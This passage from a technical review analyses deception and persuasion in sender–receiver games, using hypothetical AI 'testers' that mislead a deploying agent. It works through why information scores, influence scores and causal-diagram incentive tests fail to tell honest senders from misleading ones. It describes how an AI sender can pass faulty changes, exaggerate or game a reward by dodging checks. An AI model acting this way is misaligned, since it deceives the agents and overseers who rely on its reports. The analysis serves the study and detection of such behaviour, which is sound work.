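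Noise helped the receiver in cheap talk, but it doesn't here. Le Treust and Tomala note that a sender able to commit could build the same noise into its own rule, so adding noise to the channel can't give the sender anything new.

### Restrictions that help the receiver

Receivers sometimes gain when a sender knows less. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) gives a three-state example that fits a tester that objects to only some faults. Suppose a change is equally likely to be sound, slow or liable to crash. The deploying agent gains 1 if it ships a sound change and loses 1 if it ships either of the others. The tester gains 1 if the agent ships a sound or slow change and loses 1 if it ships one liable to crash.

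A fully informed tester sends the same message for sound and slow changes. The deploying agent then ships changes that are equally likely to be sound or slow, so it gains nothing on average, while the tester averages 2/3. Now suppose the tester can find out only whether a change is sound. Recommending some of the unsound changes would gain it nothing on average, because half of them would crash. It therefore reports truthfully, and both agents average 1/3.

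Ichihashi also proves that restricting what the sender knows has no effect on the receiver's payoff if the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state. The original tester is such a sender, because it wants every change shipped.

Having fewer messages can also help. In an example from *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2022), an advertiser knows how well a product suits each customer. The product is wrong for 65% of them, a weak match for 10% and a strong match for 25%. Customers buy if they are at least two-thirds sure of a strong match and click if they are at least two-thirds sure of a weak one. The advertiser values clicks and purchases equally.

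With three ads, the advertiser uses one for likely buyers, one for likely clickers and one that reveals a mismatch. It adds as many unsuitable customers as it can to each of the first two groups, misleading 27% of them. With only two ads, it puts all the weak and strong matches into one group and tries to get that group to buy. Including the weak matches already brings buyers close to the most doubt they will tolerate, so the advertiser can mislead only 4% of unsuitable customers. Customers can no longer tell a weak match from a strong one, but they are better off overall if they value certainty enough.

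Counting bits would not have identified either restriction. The fully informed tester separates crashing changes from the rest, and the restricted tester separates sound changes from the rest. Each message separates one of three equally likely states from the other two, so both carry 0.918 bits. In the advertising example, the two-ad rule carries more information than the three-ad rule (0.80 bits compared with 0.75). A cap of 0.78 bits would therefore permit the three-ad rule and forbid the two-ad rule, which customers may prefer.

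Both examples have more than two kinds of case, so a restriction can change which ones the sender groups together. The original tester has only two kinds, and reducing its two messages to one would leave it unable to convey any information. The designer must also know a good deal about the sender's goal. Hiding the difference between slow and crashing changes works only because the tester dislikes crashes.

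### Receivers with limited attention

Sometimes the receiver limits how much information gets through. Le Treust and Tomala relate their result to rational inattention, an approach dating to Sims (2003), in which a decision-maker's payoff falls in proportion to the mutual information between what it takes in and the facts. Suppose the deploying agent gains 1 from a correct decision, loses 0.5 for each bit it takes in, and can consult the honest tester as closely as it likes. It does best to take in only 0.159 bits and be right 80% of the time, because the gain from greater accuracy would be smaller than the loss from taking in more bits. An inattentive receiver can therefore make an honest sender look as though it were working under a cap.

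The effort of reading messages also weakens the persuasive tester, whose messages never improve the deploying agent's accuracy when reading is effortless. If reading takes any effort, the agent will ignore such messages and hold every change, so the tester must reveal enough to make reading worthwhile. Suppose the effort is equivalent to losing a flat 0.05 of accuracy per change. The tester then has to bring the agent's accuracy up to 75%, which it can do by passing 5/14 of faulty changes instead of 3/7. The share of changes shipped falls from 60% to 55% because fewer faulty ones get through. The agent is no better off overall, because the gain in accuracy only offsets the effort of reading. Aybas and Turkel mention Bloedel and Segal among the economists who study persuasion when agents care about the complexity of messages as well as the outcome.

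A receiver with its own evidence is harder to steer in some respects. Sreenivas and Larson report that when goals differ, the sender's rule favours the receiver if the receiver's observations are good, and favours the sender if they are poor. Le Treust and Tomala (2018) find that private evidence forces some actions that the sender doesn't want, but also widens the range of beliefs that the sender can produce.

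### An open question for AI safety

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether designers can make it optimal for a misaligned AI to reveal more, for example by limiting the form of its messages. It also asks how much the answer depends on the model's assumptions, such as a single dimension, full rationality and no errors. None of the limits above makes the deploying agent better off with the original tester. A restriction can work when the two agents agree about some cases and the designer knows which ones, as in the three-state tester example.

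*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a receiver learns about many facts when messages are unrestricted. An AI knows n yes-or-no facts. The receiver scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. For example, the receiver may be an agent deciding which of ten software changes to deploy, each sound with probability 0.3. Without messages, it averages 7 correct decisions. If the changes are independent, the AI's best rule for sending messages leaves that average at 7, and the receiver also gains nothing in a batch of any other size.

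If the changes are related, a message about one also reveals something about the others, and the AI may be unable to keep the receiver at even odds on every change it wants shipped. The receiver can then gain from the messages, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that its score rises at most halfway from what it would be without messages to a perfect score. For the batch of ten, this limit is 8.5. The proof uses a rule the AI can always follow, which is to name the true set of facts alongside a random decoy without saying which is which. This rule already gives the AI a good payoff, and every additional "yes" it obtains on a false fact lowers the receiver's score by a point. In their best example, with six facts, the receiver's score rises by 26%.

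AISI notes that training can change an AI's goal in response to what it has done, whereas most of economics treats the sender's goal as fixed. Payments can have a similar effect. Sreenivas and Larson let the sender ask for a share of the receiver's reward in return for its advice. Above a certain share, which depends on how far their goals differ, the sender's best policy is to always recommend what is best for the receiver. However, the sender chooses the share, and in their experiments it learned to take much of what the receiver gained from the advice.

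## Why influence scores do not separate honesty from persuasion

A misleading sender does not necessarily stand out by how much information its messages carry or how strongly they influence the receiver, as the four testers from the software example show. In the table below, the first score is the mutual information between a change's soundness and the tester's message. The second is the mutual information between the message and the deploying agent's action, calculated over all changes.

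| Tester | Bits about the change | Bits of influence on the action | How often the receiver is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Honest | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.00 |
| Persuasive | 0.281 | 0.971 | 0.70 |
| Inverted | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |

The deploying agent follows every message, so the influence score equals the entropy of its action. This entropy is 0.881 bits whether the agent ships 30% of changes or 70%, so the honest and inverted testers get the same score, even though the agent is always right when it follows the honest tester and always wrong when it follows the inverted one. The persuasive tester leads the agent to ship 60% of changes and scores higher, at 0.971 bits, but its messages convey less than a third as much information about the changes as the honest tester's.

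A cap of 0.9 bits on influence would block the persuasive tester but not the inverted one. A rule that every tester must convey at least 0.5 bits about each change would have the same result. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because the honest and inverted testers are equal on both.

### Relabelled messages and missing goals

Mutual information is a sum over pairs of values, and each term depends only on how often those values occur. If a tester swaps the words "sound" and "faulty", the terms change order but the sum stays the same. Transfer entropy, directed information, CIC and capacity share this property, since none of them contains a term for what a message means.

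For many purposes this is an advantage. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) proves that agents in any cheap-talk game can relabel the messages of an equilibrium and still have an equilibrium, provided the receiver's responses change to match. So whenever messages affect what the receiver does, the agents could reach the same outcome through literal lies. A deploying agent that has learned to reverse the inverted tester's messages is as well off as one with an honest tester, and a score that treated the two pairs differently would be wrong. Harm occurs when the receiver's interpretation doesn't match the sender's code, and mutual information doesn't take that interpretation into account.

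Mutual information also doesn't account for the agents' goals. The three-state game with a compromise act, described in the first section, has two equilibria. In the first, the sender uses one message for the first two states, and the receiver responds with the compromise. The sender averages 10 and the receiver 8.67. In the second, the sender uses one message for the second and third states, and the receiver responds with the act that is best for it in both. The receiver averages 10 and the sender 4.67. The mutual information between states and acts is 0.92 bits in both equilibria, so it can't show which agent the outcome favors.

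Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found more extreme cases in their sample of games. In one game, the two agents rank the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state, yet an equilibrium exists with 0.67 bits of mutual information between states and acts, out of a possible 1.58. A different game, in which the agents had high common interest, had an equilibrium with only 0.03 bits. Common interest doesn't guarantee that there is anything to communicate, because the same act may be best for both agents in every state.

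### Scoring one message at a time

An average can hide messages that mislead. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in the 2010 book *Signals* that a message's content is the set of shifts it makes in the probabilities of the possible states. For each state, the shift is:

log₂ [p(state | message) / p(state)]

The shift for the true state is positive when the message makes the truth more probable and negative when it makes it less probable. For the persuasive tester, three cases can arise:

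| Change and message | Share of all changes | Probability of the truth | Shift in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, called "sound" | 0.30 | 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.737 |
| Faulty, called "sound" | 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.5 | −0.485 |
| Faulty, called "faulty" | 0.40 | 0.7 to 1 | +0.515 |

The weighted average is 0.281 bits, which is the tester's mutual information. Nearly a third of the tester's messages make the truth less probable, but the other messages outweigh them in the average.

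Skyrms calls a message misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense (quoted in Fallis and Lewis, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*). He judges both benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state. The persuasive tester's false report of "sound" meets every condition, because a deploying agent that knew the true state would have held the change.

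The inverted tester passes the same test because Skyrms's probabilities come from the sender's actual rule. Under that rule, "sound" proves that a change is faulty, so every message raises the probability of the truth to 1. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* notes that a signal's informational content is the same whether the receiver responds with the best act in every state or the worst. Skyrms's measure therefore flags the tester whose messages the agent understands, but not the inverted tester, whose messages it misunderstands.

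### When is a message misleading?

Critics have mostly objected that Skyrms's definition covers too much. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. When a player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is wrong, so the empty cup counts as misleading under the definition, even though the player has plainly learned something. In the three-state game, the sender's message for the first two states produces the same shift. Skyrms had called that message deceptive, but *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* classifies it as strategic withholding.

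Under the definition, two pieces of misleading evidence can also combine into evidence that is not misleading. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is true. Evidence that raises the probability of the first two states to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 counts as misleading, because it makes the second state, which is false, more likely. Further evidence that changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 also counts as misleading, because it makes the third state more likely. Yet together, the two pieces of evidence make the true state more likely and both false states less likely.

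Fallis and Lewis instead call a message misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state, while the Brier rule adds up squared errors over all states. Under all the proposed measures, however, ruling out a false state improves accuracy. The choice of measure does not matter when there are only two states, as in the software example, because one probability can fall only if the other rises. The persuasive tester's false report of "sound" is therefore misleading under every measure.

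Fallis and Lewis also change what counts as a benefit. In one of their games, a misleading message earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Skyrms's definition makes this deception. But another message would have earned the sender 12 without misleading anyone, so the misleading one looks more like a mistake. They require a benefit that explains why the sender keeps sending the message, and they drop the condition that the receiver must lose, because people also tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. (Definitions based on the sender's intent come up in the next section.)

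Under their accuracy test, Fallis and Lewis had to conclude that an established form of mimicry doesn't mislead its victims. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once this pattern is established, a male can infer from the signal that either a mate or a predator is nearby, but the relative odds of the two are the same as before. As with the empty cup, the signal rules out only the possibility that neither is there. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later offered a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

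*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* takes a similar approach, defining a signal's functional content as the states in which acting on the signal leaves both agents better off than they would be without signals. When the persuasive tester says "sound", shipping benefits both agents only if the change is sound. The message therefore means that the change is sound, and it is false when the change is faulty. The definition applies only to stable arrangements, and this one is stable only because the tester is committed to its rule. With the inverted tester, there is no state in which both agents gain from acting on "sound", so the definition gives the message no content that could be false, unless the message keeps the content it had under the honest tester.

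In 2011, Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested a test for deception that doesn't require measuring accuracy. Some uses of a signal help keep the receiver responding to it, while deceptive uses would undermine that response if they became more common. The persuasive tester closely fits the description of a deceptive user because it already passes as many faulty changes as the deploying agent will tolerate.

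Fallis and Lewis object that a message can mislead the receiver without undermining communication. They modify the three-state game so that the sender has a separate message for each of the first two states but sends the wrong one 2/9 of the time. The wrong message lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9. The receiver still takes the compromise act, and would keep doing so even if the sender always sent that message in that state. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez 2015) also presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information, although Fallis and Lewis dispute one of the examples. The test is also hard to apply to a fixed receiver, which would keep responding no matter how often the sender misled it.

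The modified game also exposes a weakness in the accuracy test. The receiver chooses the same act in every state as it did when the sender used a single message for the first two states, so both agents' payoffs are unchanged. But some messages are now misleading, although none were before.

### A fair arrangement with misleading messages

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that judging individual messages is a mistake, because what matters to both agents is the whole channel from states to acts. In the three-state game, a channel designed to reach the midpoint between the sender's best outcome and the receiver's best gives the sender 7.33 on average and the receiver 9.33. One way to achieve this is to have the receiver take the compromise act 70% of the time in the first state and 30% in the second.

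If each act has its own message, the message for the compromise lowers the probability of the second state from 0.333 to 0.3, so it is misleading whenever that state is true. The logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules all give the same result as Skyrms's test here, and the sender also benefits. But this is not exploitation, because the designer chose the arrangement to balance the agents' interests.

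Martínez accepts that misleading someone for one's own benefit captures much of what people mean by deception, but objects to treating it as evidence of manipulation. None of these measures of misleadingness uses payoffs, and a distorted picture of its payoffs is probably a greater risk to a receiver than a distorted picture of the probabilities. If the sender is manipulating the receiver in the equilibrium that favours the sender, then by the same reasoning the receiver is manipulating the sender in the equilibrium that favours the receiver.

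A misleading message therefore gives an auditor reason to look more closely at an arrangement, but not enough reason to condemn it. The persuasive tester does look bad on closer inspection, because the deploying agent does no better than if the tester had sent no message.

### Do signals inform or influence?

Biologists have had a related dispute about what animal signals are for. *Redefining animal signaling* (2010) objects to the usual definition of a signal as something specialised for transmitting encoded information. It calls this idea a metaphor and argues that it conflicts with Shannon's measure, which researchers often cite to support it. In *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) reply that animals respond differently to food calls, alarm calls and the calls of different individuals, which suggests that they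 acquire information and act on it. Scarantino's *Animal communication as information-mediated influence* contrasts the two approaches and combines them in its title.

The first two columns of the table of testers correspond roughly to the two sides. A researcher measuring information would rank the honest tester above the persuasive one, while one measuring influence would rank it below. Neither researcher could tell the honest tester from the inverted one. Some older definitions avoided the problem by excluding conflict. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* quotes one that reserves "true communication" for cases in which both parties seek efficient transfer of information. By that definition, the persuasive tester isn't communicating, but an observer would have to know the tester's goal to apply it.

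### A score that can be negative

The inverted tester causes harm because the deploying agent reads its messages as if an honest tester had written them. In 2016, Gregory McWhirter based a definition of deception on this kind of mismatch between how a sender uses a signal and how the receiver reads it. As Fallis and Lewis describe it, a sender misuses a signal when it uses the signal differently from senders in general, so that a receiver accustomed to the average sender underestimates the true state. Fallis and Lewis reject this as a general definition, but a saboteur among honest testers does meet it.

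A designer can measure the gap by scoring the receiver's own probabilities. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to what turned out to be true. Let q(x | m) be the receiver's probability for state x after message m, and suppose that its initial probabilities p(x) are correct. The average gain in its log score is:

G = Σ p(x,m) log₂ [q(x | m) / p(x)]

Let p(x | m) be the correct probability given the sender's actual rule. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm splits the sum into two parts:

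G = Σ p(x,m) log₂ [p(x | m) / p(x)] − Σ p(x,m) log₂ [p(x | m) / q(x | m)]

The first part is the mutual information between state and message. The second is the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the receiver's, averaged over messages:

G = I(X;M) − Σ p(m) D( p(· | m) ‖ q(· | m) )

The score therefore equals what the messages could have told the receiver minus a charge for misreading them. This is also the growth rate of Kelly's bettor when the bettor misjudges the tips. Suppose the deploying agent trusts messages at 95%, meaning that it gives a probability of 0.95 to whatever the tester reports:

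| Tester and reading | Mutual information | Charge for misreading | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, trusted at 95% | 0.881 | 0.074 | +0.807 |
| Inverted, trusted at 95% | 0.881 | 4.322 | −3.441 |
| Inverted, read correctly | 0.881 | 0 | +0.881 |
| Persuasive, trusted at 95% | 0.281 | 0.748 | −0.467 |
| Persuasive, read correctly | 0.281 | 0 | +0.281 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed score separates the honest tester from the inverted one by more than 4 bits. Inverted messages are harmless to a receiver that has learned to reverse them, and the score reflects this too.

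The score works less well for the persuasive tester. When the receiver reads messages correctly, the charge is zero and the score equals the mutual information, which is never negative. The persuasive tester therefore scores 0.281 bits more than silence, although the deploying agent is right 70% of the time in both cases. An agent that trusts this tester at 95% ships the same changes as one that reads its messages correctly, so explaining the tester's rule to the agent would raise the score from −0.467 to +0.281 without changing any decisions.

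The size of a negative score is also a poor guide to the damage. With the inverted tester, the deploying agent follows every message and is wrong every time at both 60% and 95% trust, but the score is −0.44 at 60% and −3.44 at 95%. If the agent trusts the tester completely, the score is minus infinity. The score can also be negative when messages help. A tester that misjudges one change in four, whether the change is sound or faulty, scores −0.25 at 95% trust, but an agent that follows it is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% when it receives no message.

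### Giving some errors more weight

One response is to give more weight to errors about faulty changes, since shipping a fault may do more harm than holding back a sound change. *Attention to Entropic Communication* (Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank, 2024) shows that the simplest way of doing this backfires. The paper derives the unweighted KL divergence as the only measure, up to scale, that meets four requirements for choosing what to tell a receiver. The measure must be smooth, depend only on the probability the receiver gave to the state that occurs, equal zero when the receiver's beliefs match the sender's, and be proper. Under a proper measure, the sender scores best by giving the receiver exactly the sender's own beliefs.

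Multiplying each state's term by a weight makes the measure improper. Suppose a tester thinks a change is 30% likely to be sound. If errors about faulty changes count double, the tester gets the best expected score by convincing the deploying agent that the probability of the change being sound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 18%. Rewarding testers by this score would train them to exaggerate the likelihood of faults.

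Enßlin and colleagues fix this by multiplying both agents' probabilities by the weights and rescaling each set to add up to 1 before comparing them. The honest report is then the best one again, as long as every weight is positive. The method still needs a source for the weights, which in their model come from how much the receiver's payoff depends on acting precisely in each situation.

### The value of information to a decision

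Decision analysts start from that payoff. In 1966, Ronald Howard proposed valuing information as the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. If the deploying agent earns 1 for each correct decision, the honest tester's messages are worth 0.30 per change and the persuasive tester's are worth nothing. These values match the agent's results, unlike the signed score.

The value of the tester's messages depends on the receiver's goal. For example, a second deploying agent might lose three times as much from holding a sound change as from shipping a faulty one. It would ship any change that is more than 25% likely to be sound, so without messages it would ship everything and lose an average of 0.7 per change. With the persuasive tester, it would hold the 40% of changes called "faulty", all of which are faulty, and its average loss would fall to 0.3. The same 0.281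 bits reduce the second agent's loss by 0.4 but don't reduce the first agent's at all, so a designer who knew only the messages could not tell whether the tester was helping.

The usual value of information can't be negative, because it assumes the receiver responds to each message in the best possible way. If the receiver's policy is fixed, a designer has to compare the payoffs the receiver actually gets with and without the message. The inverted tester then scores −0.70, since the agent's accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0. This realised value ranks the testers sensibly, but it gives the persuasive tester the same score as the silent one, because it compares each tester with silence rather than with an honest message.

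### What each repair has to know

Sobel uses a different baseline, comparing a message with the others the sender could have sent. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision, and deceptive if another would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. When a change is faulty, the persuasive tester could have said "faulty" and the deploying agent would have held the change back, so the false "sound" is both deceptive and damaging. The damage averages 0 for the honest tester, 0.30 for the persuasive one and 1.00 for the inverted one.

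All of these repairs need the true state, which is often unavailable. In the software example, it eventually becomes clear whether a shipped change was sound, but this may never become clear for a held one. An auditor who saw only the shipped changes would find that none were faulty with the honest tester, half were faulty with the persuasive tester, and all were faulty with the inverted one. That is enough to raise suspicion, but the auditor would not learn how many sound changes the inverted tester had blocked. The signed score also requires the receiver's probabilities, which a program that outputs only "ship" or "hold" doesn't provide. The value of information and Sobel's damage require the receiver's payoffs instead.

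To compare a sender with an honest one, an auditor also needs to know what the sender knew. Consider a test suite that passes every sound change but, because its tests are weak, also passes 3/7 of the faulty ones. It reports each result truthfully. Its messages, the deploying agent's actions and the outcomes all occur with the same probabilities as with the persuasive tester, so any score in this section calculated from those records is the same for both. But the persuasive tester knew which changes were faulty, while the weak suite could not detect the faulty ones it passed. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look inside the tester or check its results against those of another tester with access to the same evidence.

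## Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to influence

The persuasive tester and the weak test suite leave identical records, but only the persuasive tester gains when a faulty change ships. A causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and goals, makes this kind of difference explicit. An analyst can use it to identify what an agent has a reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that uses only the arrows in the diagram, so the analyst doesn't have to measure how much the messages influence the receiver.

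### The tester as a diagram

The software example needs four nodes:

- Soundness is a chance node. Each change is sound with probability 0.3.
- The message is the tester's decision. An arrow runs from soundness to the message, because the tester knows whether the change is sound before it writes.
- The action, ship or hold, belongs to the deploying agent. If that agent no longer learns, the tester can treat the action as a chance node that depends on the message.
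- The tester's goal is worth 1 if the change ships and 0 otherwise, so an arrow runs from the action to the goal.

An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The other arrows show direct causes.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that a decision could affect one variable and nothing else. The tester has such an incentive over the action A if, whichever of its best policies it follows, some message m gives:

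E[U with A as it would be after m] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the tester's payoff. Suppose the deploying agent follows every message. The tester's best message is then "sound", which earns it 1. If the action changed to what it would have been after "faulty", and everything else stayed as it was under the best policy, the tester would earn 0. The payoffs differ, so the tester has an incentive to control the action.

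The graphical test replaces this calculation. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the goal. Here the path is message → action → goal. No arrow leads from the message to soundness, so the tester cannot have an incentive to control soundness, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. When a path exists, only some payoffs and probabilities produce an incentive. If the deploying agent ignored the tester's messages, for example, the tester would have nothing to gain.

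The test doesn't show the direction of the influence. A tester that earns 1 for each correct decision and a saboteur that earns 1 for each wrong one have the same path through the action. Their diagrams are identical because both goals depend on soundness and on the action. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram can't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

A related test shows whether the tester has a reason to let its messages depend on the truth. A variable has a response incentive if every best policy reacts to it. To check for one, an analyst deletes each arrow that carries information the decision-maker can't use, then looks for a remaining path from the variable to the decision. For the tester that wants every change shipped, the arrow from soundness to the message is deleted, because soundness makes no difference to whether a given message gets the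 change shipped. Its best policy is to say "sound" every time. The arrow stays for the tester that earns 1 for each correct decision, and for the saboteur, which has to know the truth to invert it.

### When the receiver also decides

The persuasive tester calls 40% of changes "faulty" because the deploying agent knows the tester's rule and would disregard its messages if it always said "sound". A diagram with one decision-maker leaves out the deploying agent's response to the rule.

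Koller and Milch (2003) extended influence diagrams to several agents, giving each agent its own decision and goal nodes. In the software example, the action becomes the deploying agent's decision, and that agent gets its own goal, which depends on soundness and the action. An arrow from the message to the action shows that the agent sees the message before deciding. There is no arrow from soundness to the action because the agent can't observe soundness. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gave these diagrams a causal meaning and added a node for the rule each agent follows. An arrow from one agent's rule to another's shows that the second agent's best rule depends on the first's. The deploying agent's best rule depends on the tester's, since the meaning of "sound" depends on the cases in which the tester says it. That dependence would disappear if the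 deploying agent could see soundness directly.

The extra nodes separate two kinds of intervention. An experimenter can change one agent's behaviour before the others choose their rules, so they can adapt, or afterwards, so they can't. Hammond and colleagues use a job market with the same structure as the software example. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A firm can't see which is which, but it can see who went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and studying takes away 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

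Suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university. A firm that knows about the lottery learns nothing from a degree, so it does best to hire everyone, and workers receive 4.25 on average. A firm that doesn't know about it keeps hiring only graduates, and with the same payoffs workers receive 1.75 on average. The uninformed firm is like a fixed receiver whose sender has changed its rule.

Everitt and colleagues proved their path test for a single decision. To apply it to a team, an analyst has to hold the other agents' rules fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a deployed receiver that no longer learns, but less so during joint training, when the sender's incentives can change as the receiver adapts.

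### Training without the path

If an incentive comes from a path, a designer can try to train the agent as though the path weren't there. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate parts of an environment. These are parts, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy for deliberate steering to do harm. For the tester, the method works as follows:

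1. Choose the path the tester must not exploit, which is message → action → goal.
2. Choose a baseline message that doesn't depend on what the tester is about to send, such as silence or an honest report.
3. Work out what the deploying agent would do after the baseline message.
4. Score each possible message as if the deploying agent had taken that baseline action, but let the message have its usual effect along every other path.
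5. Train the tester to maximise this score.

If A(m) is the action after message m and m₀ is the baseline, message m scores U(m, A(m₀)) instead of U(m, A(m)).

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained with the person's position fixed at "on the path" gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short route. This training removes the benefit of pushing, whereas an influence penalty would lower the agent's score for moving the person.

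Applied to the tester, the method removes its motive to inform as well as its motive to mislead. If the baseline is silence, the deploying agent holds every change, so every message scores 0. If the baseline is an honest message, sound changes score 1 and faulty ones 0, whatever message the tester actually sends. A tester that earns 1 for each correct decision also loses both motives, because its message still affects its reward through the deploying agent's action.

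Two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) show when this matters. In the first, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and an opponent that sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. Without a safeguard, the signaller learns to defend every time. By the game's payoffs, this earns it 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for honest behaviour, and the opponent makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path through the opponent's decision, the signaller still had its direct reward of 1, so it learned to retreat when weak.

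In the second game, the signaller knows which of three numbers is correct, and the other agent bets on one after seeing the signal. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. All of its reward comes through the other agent's bet. Removing that path made every policy score the same, so the signaller learned nothing, even though honest signals would have helped both agents most of the time.

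The baseline also affects behaviour unrelated to deception. Suppose the tester can write release notes, which add 1 to its score if the change ships and subtract 0.2 whether or not it ships. With silence as the baseline, the training score is calculated as if nothing ships, so the tester never writes notes. With an honest baseline, it writes them for every sound change. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to derive the baseline from a policy the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, they suggest estimating how the delicate part would develop naturally, or holding it at its present value.

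### Rewarding accuracy

A designer who controls the tester's reward can change the tester's goal without changing the path, for example by rewarding the tester for each correct decision the deploying agent makes. A fully informed tester then does best by being honest with an agent that follows its messages. But the tester still has an incentive to control the action, which can be a problem when the tester is unsure or when the two agents weigh mistakes differently. Suppose testers report probabilities, and the deploying agent ships only if it is 95% sure, because faults do serious damage. A tester that is 80% sure a change is sound expects a correct decision 80% of the time if the change ships and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so it gains by reporting 95%.

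The other option is to reward the tester for the accuracy of its report. The goal then depends on soundness and the message, and the action no longer lies on any path to it. A scoring rule that rewards the tester most for stating its true probability removes the reason to exaggerate. Unlike the tester with the blocked path, this one still has a reason to be informative, and the deploying agent benefits as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. That reward gives the system an incentive to shift users' opinions in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

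Rewarding a tester for accurate reports works only if the designer can check them whatever the deploying agent does. Suppose the designer learns the truth only about changes that ship, and deducts a point for each wrong report. A tester with any doubt about a change can avoid the risk of a deduction by calling it "faulty", because the change then never ships and nobody checks the report. The deploying agent's action is back on a path to the tester's goal, because it determines which reports the designer can score.

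### Influence that needs no incentive

Removing a system's incentive to influence users doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked visited more often. Treating preferences as delicate, they trained recommenders with each of the three kinds of baseline and compared them with ordinary ones over 100 runs. All three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

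Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. A fixed receiver fails this requirement. Suppose we remove the tester's path through the action, but the tester must still write a bug report whenever it says "faulty", which takes effort. It will call every change "sound" to avoid the work. A deploying agent trained on the honest tester will then ship the faulty changes too, although the tester gains nothing when they ship.

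The method also needs a correct diagram. If a third agent summarises the tester's messages for the deploying agent and the designer leaves it out, a path from message to summary to action remains. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers know part of the causal structure because they built it, but diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The baseline can also be hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments on the real system generally can't identify an effect that travels along only some paths, because that would require a person to respond to two different histories at once. Designers can calculate the baseline in a simulation, and can approximate it if the receiver is a program they can save and rerun. They must also control the sender's training, so the method won't work for an agent that belongs to somebody else or has already turned against the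 team.

### Intention and deception

An incentive describes what every best policy would exploit, but an agent may fail to exploit it, for example because it had too little training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention to capture why an agent chose the policy it actually follows. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have found some other action just as good if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were guaranteed, Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway wouldn't change his mind, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

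By this definition, the persuasive tester intends to influence the action, because honest reports would suit it equally well if 60% of changes were going to ship regardless. The honest tester that earns 1 for each correct decision also intends to influence the action, because it would have no reason to care about its messages if the right decisions were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so the arrows alone can't distinguish these testers here either.

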